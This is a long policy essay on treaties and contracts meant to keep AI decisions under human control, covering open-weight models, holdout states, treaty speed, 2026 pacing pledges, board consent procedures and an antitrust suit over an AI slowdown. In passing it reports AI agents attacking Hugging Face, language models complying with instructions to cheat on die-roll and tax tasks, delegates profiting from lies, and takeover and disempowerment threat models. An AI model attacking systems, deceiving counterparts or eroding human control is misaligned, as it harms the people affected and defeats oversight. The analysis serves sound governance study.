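Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't take the copies back, and nobody can negotiate with everyone who has downloaded them. Scher and colleagues estimate that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MIRI's draft agreement would ban new training on that scale but not the use of existing models. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to run on a single chip such as the H100, and the draft would let owners keep many more chips than that unmonitored.

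An agreement could still prohibit the release of more capable models, which would limit what people could delegate to AI in future. For models already in circulation, it has to regulate users. This is possible with a bank, which needs a licence and has customers who can complain, but much harder with a criminal or someone working alone at home.

### A million small decisions to delegate

Many small firms and individuals could together weaken human control, even though none of them matters much alone. A shopkeeper who lets AI choose stock and set prices saves a few hours a week. If a million shopkeepers do the same, AI systems decide much of what people can buy. Almost none of these shopkeepers would take part in negotiations, and one who kept making these decisions personally would make no visible difference.

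Governments can bind holdouts by law, but when inspections are rare, the fines needed to deter violations can be too large to impose. Suppose that a shop saves 5,000 a year by breaking the rule and inspectors visit one shop in 1,000 each year. The fine would have to exceed 5 million to deter the shop, and no court would impose that on a shopkeeper.

A government could exempt small firms, but a large lender might then split itself into hundreds of small ones, so the law would have to count firms with the same owner together. The government could also regulate the companies that sell AI to shops. If five suppliers served most of the market, inspectors could check whether each product left the important choices to a person. Shopkeepers could still switch to an open-weight model, though many would not bother just to save a few hours of work. The government should first ask whether a rule is worth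 having, since many shopkeepers, and perhaps their customers, are better off without the extra work it would create.

### What aligned AI can do about holdouts

Aligned AI should help most with small states that object mainly to the cost. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes terms that vary by country. Low-emitting developing countries would have until 2055 to reach net zero and could face lower tariffs if they stayed out, but the largest emitters would get no such allowances. For each of 100 states, AI delegates could look for the cheapest package of deadlines, aid and penalties that the state would accept.

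AI could also compare customs records with chip sales to find undeclared data centres, and check the records of far more small firms. If it checked one shop in five each year, the fine in the earlier example would only have to exceed 25,000. But the government would then read the business records of 200,000 shopkeepers a year to protect human control, and some people would reasonably consider that a bad trade.

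Better bargaining does not help when a state refuses on principle. A government may reject foreign inspectors on any terms, or it may share Tom Davidson's doubts about keeping decisions in human hands. Its AI delegate, if aligned, will represent either position faithfully.

Aligned AI doesn't remove the advantage of being the last to join either. When 19 of the 20 states have signed, the last one needs only 0.7 to make joining worthwhile, but its signature is worth 5.7 to the others, so it can ask for almost eight times what it needs. This gives every state a reason to wait for the others to sign. In Barrett's model, if states choose in turn and nobody penalises outsiders, the first 16 refuse and the last four have to join. A capable AI delegate would see this and try to commit its state to staying out before the other delegates could do the same.

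The members could respond by binding themselves never to pay latecomers, perhaps through an AI enforcer that blocks such payments. The last state would then join if it believed them and they also imposed a penalty above 0.7. But if it had already bound itself to stay out unless they paid it 3, it would stay out and suffer the penalty, and the 19 members would lose the 5.7 they would have gained from its restraint.

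## Keeping the agreement current as AI changes

The banks' third draft would not cover an AI that designed a new loan for each customer, so the officers could keep reading 20 files a day without seeing the important decisions. Two banks can amend a contract in weeks, but states need much longer.

### How long treaties take

| Agreement | Formal talks to signature | Signature to force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
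| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 to 1993, almost 13 years | 4 years 3 months | 17 years |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | 1982 to 1991, 9 years | 3 years 4 months | 12 years 5 months |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 to September 1987, 9 months | 15 months | 2 years 1 month |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Since 2014, nothing signed | – | Over 12 years so far |

The Montreal Protocol looks quick partly because governments had already negotiated a framework for it, the Vienna Convention of 1985. The protocol took seven years from the start of those earlier talks.

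National laws can be slow too. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei pointed out that Congress can take several years to act. He worried that even the steps governments had begun to take were at least a year behind the technology.

One common measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gives about four months. At four months per doubling, task length would grow 64-fold during two years of talks. The estimate depends heavily on the period covered. METR, the research organisation that pioneered the measure, reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).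 Over two years, task length would grow nearly 300-fold at the faster rate and 13-fold at the slower one.

Extending these figures very far gives implausible results. In the time START I took, a four-month doubling would turn a one-hour task into one of about 16 million years. The measure has also become unreliable for the strongest models. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current test tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. A test can't locate the limit of a model that completes nearly every task in it. The tasks are also mostly in software, so even an accurate figure would be little help in predicting when an AI could run a lending department.

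### Outdated rules and impatient parties

A rule can go out of date even while everyone still supports it. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer who stayed just under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations could, after two years, build a model that would take about 8 × 10²⁴ operations today. The treaty would then permit much more capable models than its drafters intended, even if nobody broke it.

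Fast progress also changes what the parties want. A party that expects to be stronger next year has a reason to delay signing, or to sign now and break the agreement later.

When the parties reopen an agreement to update outdated rules, any party that has gained strength since the last meeting can ask for better terms. Keeping the text fixed protects the weaker party from those demands, but as AI changes, the rules may soon address the wrong threats.

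### Rules that change without a new treaty

The parties could include a trigger that automatically tightens a rule when AI reaches some measured capability. AI companies have published many such promises. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends releasing them early and revising them often, since mature research on AI risk could take decades. He would judge a company partly by how often it revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed.

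Frequent revision also lets a company weaken a promise just before it becomes hard to keep. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released such a model, Claude Opus 4, without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, and that it did have capability thresholds for the fourth. When Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Two banks could require both signatures for any change to a trigger, but a bank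 that profited from the outdated trigger would then refuse to sign.

A trigger also needs a measurement that competitors trust. In OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A score of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it had to choose among eight equally likely pieces, so lower is better. But developers cut text into pieces differently, which can change the score even when models predict the text equally well. Suppose two models each have 3,000 bits of uncertainty about the same page (a bit is the uncertainty in one coin toss). One cuts the page into 1,000 pieces, with an average of 3 bits in each, and scores 2³ = 8. The other cuts it into 1,500 pieces, with an average of 2 bits in each, and scores 2²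 = 4, although it predicts the page no better.

The parties could fix this by agreeing on the text and counting uncertainty per letter. A second weakness is harder to fix. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become far more capable without setting off the trigger.

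Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for cutting a chemical the treaty already covers by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The change binds every member without ratification, normally six months after formal notice. In 1987 the industrial countries had agreed only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1999. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a near-total ban from 1996.

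Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. For the banks, lowering the daily limit from 20 files to 15 would be an adjustment, while extending the clause to AI-designed loans would be an amendment. An AI agreement is likely to need many amendments, because AI's uses change as well as its strength. A two-thirds vote also doesn't help when an agreement has only two members, and a superpower is unlikely to accept being outvoted.

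Parties could delegate revisions to an expert body, which can meet as often as it likes. But revisions can still be slow if governments keep the final vote. After the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used its simplified procedure to add Novichok agents to its list of the most strictly controlled chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. A body that could act alone would be faster, but states resist giving any body that power over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

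### Agreements that expire

Forethought suggests that powers might accept a deal more readily if it had an expiry date. A short agreement limits how long a bad rule can last and how much either side can lose by signing. But it also gives both sides a date after which the agreement no longer penalizes them for breaking its terms.

In the insurers' repeated game, an insurer kept its word if it valued next year's earnings at least half as much as this year's. If the agreement ends each year unless both insurers renew it, the weight an insurer puts on next year, multiplied by the chance of renewal, must be at least one half. An insurer that discounts at 10 per cent will therefore cheat if it thinks renewal is less than 55 per cent likely, so doubts about renewal can end an agreement before it expires.

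Arms control treaties can expire before a replacement is in force. START I expired in December 2009, 14 months before its successor came into force, and that successor expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, by contrast, never expires. Once it had been in force for 30 years, any of the states with voting rights could call a conference to review it. If the conference adopted a change that failed to come into force within two years, any member could give notice to leave. No state has called a conference since this became possible in 1991. The old terms continue unless somebody acts, so there is no period without rules for a cheat to exploit. But 30 years suited a continent where little was changing. An AI agreement might need a review every six months, and governments would barely have time to finish one before starting the next.

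Frequent reviews can keep an agreement in force while power shifts, but the weakening side would have to give up more each time. In Forethought's example of two powers with logarithmic utility and 10,000 units to divide, a leader with a 50 per cent chance of winning the race would accept as little as 100 units instead of racing. At 75 per cent it needs 1,000, and at 99 per cent about 9,120. Staged renegotiation could replace an even split with one the leader still prefers to racing. The other side might reasonably ask for a minimum share that no review could reduce.

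AI delegates could renegotiate every night, which would solve the problem of speed by removing people from the process. This would be dangerous for the banks because AI systems would be rewriting the limit on what AI may decide. The directors could instead let the delegates move the daily limit between 15 and 25 files, with any other change going back to the boards. As in the Montreal distinction, AI would make the adjustments and people would make the amendments. The arrangement would keep pace only with changes that people foresaw when they set the range.

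### The attempts to set a pace in 2026

During 2026 AI developers began to talk about "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI's capabilities without stopping it.

| Attempt | What it binds | For how long | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' open letter, July | Nobody | – | Nobody |
| Amodei's essay, September | Anthropic must admit outside evaluators | Indefinitely | The evaluators, as far as Anthropic gives them access |
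| US–China dialogue, September | Both governments are to hold talks and set up an incident channel | No end date, with an exchange due by November | Nobody |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic decides when to resume |
| Anthropic's waiting period, 30 November | Its use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days a model | Anthropic defines the exceptions |
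| Amodei's proposed law, 30 November | All frontier developers, if Congress passes it | 60 to 90 days for each much stronger model, or longer | Government agencies or licensed auditors |
| OpenAI's reply, 30 November | OpenAI will publish its perplexity figures | No end date | Nobody named |

In a letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The think tank recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with American rules and extending them abroad later may be better. It argues that this would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to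 exploit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was alarmed that AI had started to speed up the building of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it well. He proposed three steps. Anthropic bound itself only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. For the second, companies in democracies would have to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and some of that coordination would need government help to be legal. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

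METR has since begun evaluating Anthropic from inside. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praised the commitment but argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators the full access it implied, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide. An evaluator with less access than an employee can still find breaches, but the company has some influence over which ones.

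In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, set out principles for a law and described what the company was doing without one. It had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported his view that this is "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At a four-month doubling time, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so the delay to Anthropic's progress is probably shorter than that.

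Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm when training resumes. It also notes that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, described postponing a run "for more than a month". Because lying in a prospectus carries legal risk, the post accepts that the company probably did postpone something. The prospectus is decent evidence of a past delay, but it gave investors no right to make Anthropic wait longer.

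The new waiting period is meant to slow a loop in which each model quickly helps build a better one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* pointed out that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the law. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 120 days and can do no work on the next one while it waits. A 14-day wait would then lengthen the cycle by 12 per cent, and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. The true effect would be smaller, because the company can keep working with its older models.

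OpenAI published its post a few hours after Amodei's. The company proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved, and asks developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The missing details include where the first limit would lie, who would verify it and what would happen to a company that ignored it.

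OpenAI also complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". If its rivals feel the same way, the companies are in something close to an assurance game, and reliable inspections might be enough.

The governments have agreed to less than the companies have proposed. In September the White House announced regular exchanges with China on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The channel could still prevent a crisis if one government mistook an accident for an attack, but it doesn't restrict what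 either country builds or delegates to AI.

### Whether faster bargaining would be fast enough

Optimists can point to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which negotiators finished in under two weeks in July 1963 and which was in force by October. The negotiators had five years of earlier talks to draw on, and the Cuban missile crisis was fresh in their minds. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* expects a similar emergency for AI, in which a president makes critical decisions with no time to build a technical bureaucracy first. AI delegates would be very useful then, because they could keep hundreds of complete drafts ready for different crises, revise them every week, and track which terms each side had already found tolerable.

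But drafting is only part of the delay. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect four years and three months after countries began signing it, and most of that time passed before 65 of them had ratified it. Even if AI had written the text overnight, that period would have spanned nearly 13 four-month doublings. Legislators can ratify faster when they are frightened, but then they have less time to understand what they are approving.

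Building trust also takes time. Suppose that inspectors visit every three months and have a 50 per cent chance each time of catching a party that cheats continuously. They would have a 94 per cent chance of catching it within four visits, but by then a year and three doublings would have passed. An AI auditor that made an equally good check every week would reach 94 per cent in a month. AI can therefore speed up trust as well as bargaining, provided that the parties let the auditor in before the balance between them changes. Parties that expect to pull ahead have the least reason to agree to this.

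Meanwhile, power may be shifting faster. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. Rivals also suspect one another's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) remarked that Anthropic had called for a slowdown in June, days after reportedly filing to go public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development". Trump also rejected a slowdown. Higher stakes have so far made the companies more willing to discuss restraint, but have not led any two rivals to accept the same limit.

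Three months is too soon to call this a failure, since the fastest treaty in the table took two years, but it is also most of a doubling period. The powers could save time by first agreeing on who may change the numbers, how quickly, and what minimum each side keeps, while neither knows which side later changes will favour. They could then start with a weak limit and tighten it, as the Montreal Protocol's members did.

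## Keeping humans the authors of what they sign

Suppose the banks' AI delegates negotiate a 300-page agreement overnight. Each delegate writes its board a one-page summary and recommends signing. The directors ask it a few questions, like the answers and vote yes. They have legally consented, but they would have voted the same way on a different agreement with the same summary.

Directors are the authors of an agreement, in a sense worth protecting, if they meet four conditions:

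1. They set its aims, by saying what they want to protect and what they would give up for it.
2. They understand its terms well enough to predict what it will make their bank do.
3. They can refuse it, because the bank could live with having no deal.
4. They can undo it later, in practice as well as on paper.

A board can meet one of these and fail another. If a bank has the right to cancel but has dismissed everyone who could run its lending without AI, it can't really undo anything. (Borrowers, who have no seat at the table, are a separate problem.)

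The ability to undo an agreement limits the damage when the other conditions fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back, so depending on AI or delegating to it for a while doesn't qualify. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to become like the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, and that could make it unrealistic for people to regain their influence.

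### Whether people need to know the details

Tom Davidson thinks people could safely give up most of this decision-making. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he expects humans to make almost none of the decisions once AI is more competent, and compares leaving big decisions to people with leaving them to a ten-year-old. He cares whether the decisions are good for people and are ones they would have wanted. People who own wealth or hold office could still push for such decisions, with truthful AI to tell them where their interests lie.

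We already accept something like this. Few home buyers could explain every clause of their mortgage, so they rely on a lawyer. But they can usually find out whether lawyers in general are any good. Davidson's best argument against his own view is that people may not get truthful AI even when developers know how to build it. Customers may prefer flattery, governments may prefer AI that justifies what they were already doing, and developers may stop selling systems that make them look bad. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts it, partly because AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to where they can't.

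Jan Kulveit objects that formal authority may stop meaning anything. In the discussion of Davidson's post, he pointed out that British officials do many things in the name of the King, who has little say in them. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from the customs collectors of around the 13th century, when the king had a lot of say over what they collected and could spend the money.

Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, he expects the people in charge to end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, a republic becomes something close to a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals.

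Another participant replied that kings did see it coming. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II defied it and was deposed, and the French executed Louis XVI. Only after that did British kings give up their remaining powers peacefully, knowing what might happen if they refused. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the surrender of others. That is much closer to the usual story of AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

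The history partly supports both sides. Parliament won its supremacy by force, but the royal veto then faded through disuse. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse a bill, in 1708, and Parliament has never needed to abolish the power. A board that approves every proposal for ten years could lose its veto in the same way, without first being defeated, because the directors chose the delegate themselves. The participant who described the executions also thought that some kings gave up power because writers had persuaded them to. A delegate that explains the terms to the board could persuade the directors to do the same.

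### What people do when agreeing is easy

Most people don't read the contracts they accept. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen reported in 2014 that only one or two in 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement.

People who are made to look at a text may still not understand it. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, asked 293 parents to decide whether their child could use a learning app. The parents had to scroll through its privacy policy, then answer six questions about it, and needed five correct answers to pass. Of those who saw plain text, 17 per cent passed, and half spent ten seconds or less on the policy. An illustrated recap raised the pass rate to 42 per cent, but the samples were too small for the improvement to be statistically reliable.

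In the groups where parents could consent regardless of their quiz score, 97 per cent of both those who failed and those who passed agreed to the policy. Across the whole experiment, 85 per cent said they understood the terms, so we would learn very little by asking directors whether they understand an agreement.

Other groups had to pass the quiz before they could consent, and they got a second try. Two thirds of those who retook it improved, but many still failed. Even with the recap and a second attempt, only 26 of 48 parents passed. If the nine directors of a bank did no better, all nine would pass about once in 250 tries. Directors have more at stake than the parents, who were judging an imaginary request in a paid study that took about eight minutes, but the directors also have a harder text.

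The obvious remedy is a summary written by AI. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) reports interviews with legal experts about a tool that keeps a contract's full text but prints the less important words in grey. Four of them preferred AI-generated summaries, and one would "probably" trust a summary more. Another liked that a summary interprets the text, but that interpretation is risky when the AI that wrote it also negotiated the deal. One participant suggested reading with the grey-text tool first, then using another tool to write the summary for colleagues, which seems the better order for a board too.

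These were opinions rather than test results. In an experiment published by Steyvers and colleagues in 2025, people overestimated how often a language model's answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Directors who ask their delegate for a longer explanation of a clause may therefore feel reassured without learning anything.

Delegation also changes what people ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. The proportion who were honest depended on how they reported:

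| How participants reported ten die rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By writing rules for a machine | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train a machine | about 50% |
| By setting a machine's goal on a dial from accuracy to profit | about 15% |

The last figure probably exaggerates the effect, since only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the pattern fits the researchers' explanation that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating.

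In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. When told to cheat outright, the human agents complied 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in a tax-evasion task. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the exact rates are out of date. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction.

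A board that tells its delegate to "get the best terms" sets a goal without saying how to reach it. The board can then profit from a lie it never ordered, and it no longer has a human negotiator who might refuse to lie. Instructions can also lack the detail needed to express what people want. In Anthropic's office market, the interviews about what people wanted to trade lasted under ten minutes, yet 46 per cent of participants said they would pay for such a service. That is reasonable for second-hand goods, but the company noted that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

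### How legislatures approve trade agreements

Elected legislators have long voted on agreements that others negotiated and that few of them could have drafted. Under fast track, a procedure the US Congress created in 1974 and last renewed in 2015, its members could accept or reject a trade agreement but not amend it. The 2015 version expired in 2021.

Several features made this tolerable. Congress wrote the negotiating objectives into the law. The president had to notify Congress 90 days before opening talks and again 90 days before signing, and publish the text 60 days before signing, which gave legislators time to study the deal. Members received regular reports and could see negotiating documents on request. Companies and unions sat on official committees that sent Congress conflicting opinions of the deal, and an independent agency estimated its economic effects.

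They could also say no without ruinous consequences. The European Parliament, which has a similar yes-or-no vote, rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement in 2012 by 478 votes to 39, after the EU and 22 of its member states had signed it.

The banks could easily copy the mandate, the reports and the waiting time, but rival advisers are harder to reproduce. A union's economist and a company's lawyer want different things, but if both ask the same AI model what a clause means, they may agree because of the model rather than the clause. Legislators can also summon a negotiator and ask what he gave away. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI decisions may be too complex for people to question in this way, and that any review would depend on more AI.

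Under fast track, Congress gave up the power to amend trade deals because reopening one clause with a dozen countries could undo the whole deal. AI delegates could improve on this. If they can work out overnight what else would have to change, a board can send back the clause it dislikes and keep the rest.

### A procedure for signing

The procedure below combines these lessons. The delays are rough guesses for two banks with a simple agreement and for two states with a difficult one.

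| Step | What it protects | Banks | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | Setting the aims | 5 days | 30 days |
| Reserved questions | Setting the aims | 3 days | 14 days |
| Plain-language terms | Understanding | 2 days | 7 days |
| Advice from a second AI | Understanding, refusing | 2 days | 14 days |
| Test of understanding | Understanding | 1 day | 3 days |
| Waiting period | Refusing | 14 days | 30 days |
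| Exit clause | Undoing | None | None |
| Total | | 27 days | 98 days |

The mandate should state limits as well as goals. For example, a bank's delegate may agree to anything from 15 to 25 files per officer a day, but may not give up the test files or tell the other side anything it believes to be false. The delegate has to bring reserved questions back to the board. These would include any term that moves a decision from people to AI, gives the enforcer a new power, or would take more than a year to reverse.

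The plain-language version should be a few pages long and legally binding. If it conflicts with the 300-page text, the short version should take precedence, so that nobody gains by writing a misleading summary. The long text would still fill in the gaps, because parties can easily obey a short clause in name only when it stands alone.

The second AI should come from a different developer, and the board should tell it to argue against signing. Directors don't have to trust it, since it must point to the clause it objects to, which they can read themselves. It could also write the test, with questions about consequences, such as "What happens to the daily limit if our officers catch only 65 per cent of the planted errors this quarter?" (The bank must halve it.) The practice draft might include one clause that breaks the mandate, for the directors to find. If they keep failing, the delegates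 should rewrite the terms, because a draft that nine attentive people can't follow is probably a bad one.

An exit clause need not undermine the agreement's commitment if it requires notice. An insurer that secretly drops review gains because its rival still keeps it. If the insurer gives a year's notice instead, its rival can drop review on the same day, so the insurer gets no head start and both earn less. Leaving openly therefore benefits a party only if circumstances have changed, which is when it should be able to leave. Notice gives much less protection if the departing party could use the year to prepare a decisive lead.

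Much of the procedure can overlap. If the boards write their mandates before the talks, then hear the second AI and take the test during the waiting period, the delay falls to 19 days for the banks and 51 for the states. At a four-month doubling time for the tasks AI can complete, 51 days is about two fifths of a doubling, compared with about four fifths for the full 98 days.

### Limiting the cost of a bad signature

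Some boards will pass the test and still sign something foolish. Forethought discusses this danger for deals about the wealth that advanced AI might create, citing Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people had no experience of share markets and were struggling with very high inflation, so they voluntarily sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

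Besides a test of understanding, Forethought suggests capping what anyone can stake, perhaps at 10 per cent of their eventual claim. A cap can preserve much of the benefit of a deal. Take its example of two powers that each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or 1, and suppose each promises to put a tenth of whatever it gets into a common pool, which they then split equally. The winner keeps about 9,500 units and the loser gets about 501. With logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth

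√(9,500 × 501) ≈ 2,180 units

to each power, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an even split. On the logarithmic scale, the capped deal delivers almost four fifths of the gain from sharing everything. With square-root utility it delivers a little under half.

The winner still has to hand over 500 units after winning. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the paper, objected that stronger parties have often broken deals like this. With the cap, the winner gives up less by keeping the promise, but an all-powerful winner could still break it.

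Forethought's other safeguard is to void a deal if one side seriously misjudged it, given what it could have known when it signed. Courts already release people from contracts because of duress, some kinds of mistake or grossly unfair terms, but not because of poor judgement alone. Forethought would allow wider grounds, and suggests that the parties could name a future AI model to decide. The main difficulty is distinguishing a mistake from regret. A bank may regret signing because a recession has made the banks' limit unprofitable, but that is not a mistake. It would be a mistake if the bank had signed after its delegate wrongly told it that the limit covered only loans above 50,000.

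A strong party could use such a rule to escape a deal it merely dislikes. The signing procedure makes this harder because it leaves a record. If a bank's directors correctly explained a clause in their test, the bank can't easily claim a year later that they had misunderstood it. Forethought accepts that each of its safeguards could fail and that they would also block some good deals.

### If a rival skips the steps

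When both banks must sign, a hasty bank gains little, because the agreement can't start until the careful one has signed too. Both lose the benefit in the meantime. For the two insurers, that benefit was 10 million a year each, so a 27-day delay would cost each about 740,000. The hasty bank's owners also bear the risk of terms that nobody at the bank has read.

The careful bank may suffer from that too, because a partner that doesn't know what it signed is more likely to break the agreement by accident or repudiate it once somebody explains it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a stronger version of this point about armed forces, suggesting that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control, because even distrusted humans would be less dangerous than autonomous weapons without compassion. The banks could likewise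 write the steps into the agreement, so that neither signature counts until both boards have passed the test and waited 14 days.

Careful parties lose more when their rivals can reach a deal without them. Two banks might sign a pact overnight, then offer a more careful third bank a place on worse terms. Even outside negotiations, a board that studies every large decision has to compete with companies that let AI decide. Rules for signing agreements don't address that competition, so the board would need a limit on delegating decisions to AI that also applies to those companies.

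A state that is gaining strength could also abuse the procedure by failing its own test on purpose, asking for another waiting period and then demanding better terms. To prevent this, the parties can set a deadline for each step and freeze the contested activity until that deadline passes. In a crisis, when even 51 days is too long, leaders could sign at once and let the agreement lapse after 90 days unless both sides have completed the procedure.

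## Telling a protective agreement from collusion

Borrowers have no vote on the banks' agreement. The third draft adds about 15 to the cost of each loan granted and can add days to the wait, and a borrower can't escape by switching banks because both have signed. Two banks that only wanted to charge everyone 15 more could use the same tools. Their delegates would settle the price, an AI auditor would catch secret discounts, and fines would come out of each bank's deposit. This would be collusion, an agreement among rivals to gain at the expense of customers or other outsiders.

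### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, which many reports still call xAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies broke federal competition law by agreeing to slow AI development, and that the slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the United States.

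The plaintiffs say that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his call to pace the frontier and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the July statement by AI companies' employees, which mentioned the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, but object to the companies doing it together.

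The plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. American law lets rivals do the same thing at the same time if each decides independently, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an agreement. Executives praising an essay on the day it appears is weak evidence of one. Amodei had also asked the government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and companies may lawfully lobby together for a rule that restrains them all. But Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption before giving the public confidence in their safety. He may have meant that each company should prove its own systems safe, or that they should begin holding back together.

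The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, and the reported disputes since then have been about procedure. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, described SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the joint case and invoke arbitration. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. The ruling did not decide whether the companies agreed to anything.

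Even a weak case can deter companies, because plaintiffs who win an American competition case normally receive three times their losses. If a slowdown made a subscription worth $2 a month less to 50 million people for six months, they would lose $600 million and could win $1.8 billion from the companies. A company could therefore owe large damages for keeping a voluntary pacing agreement that it could have broken without penalty.

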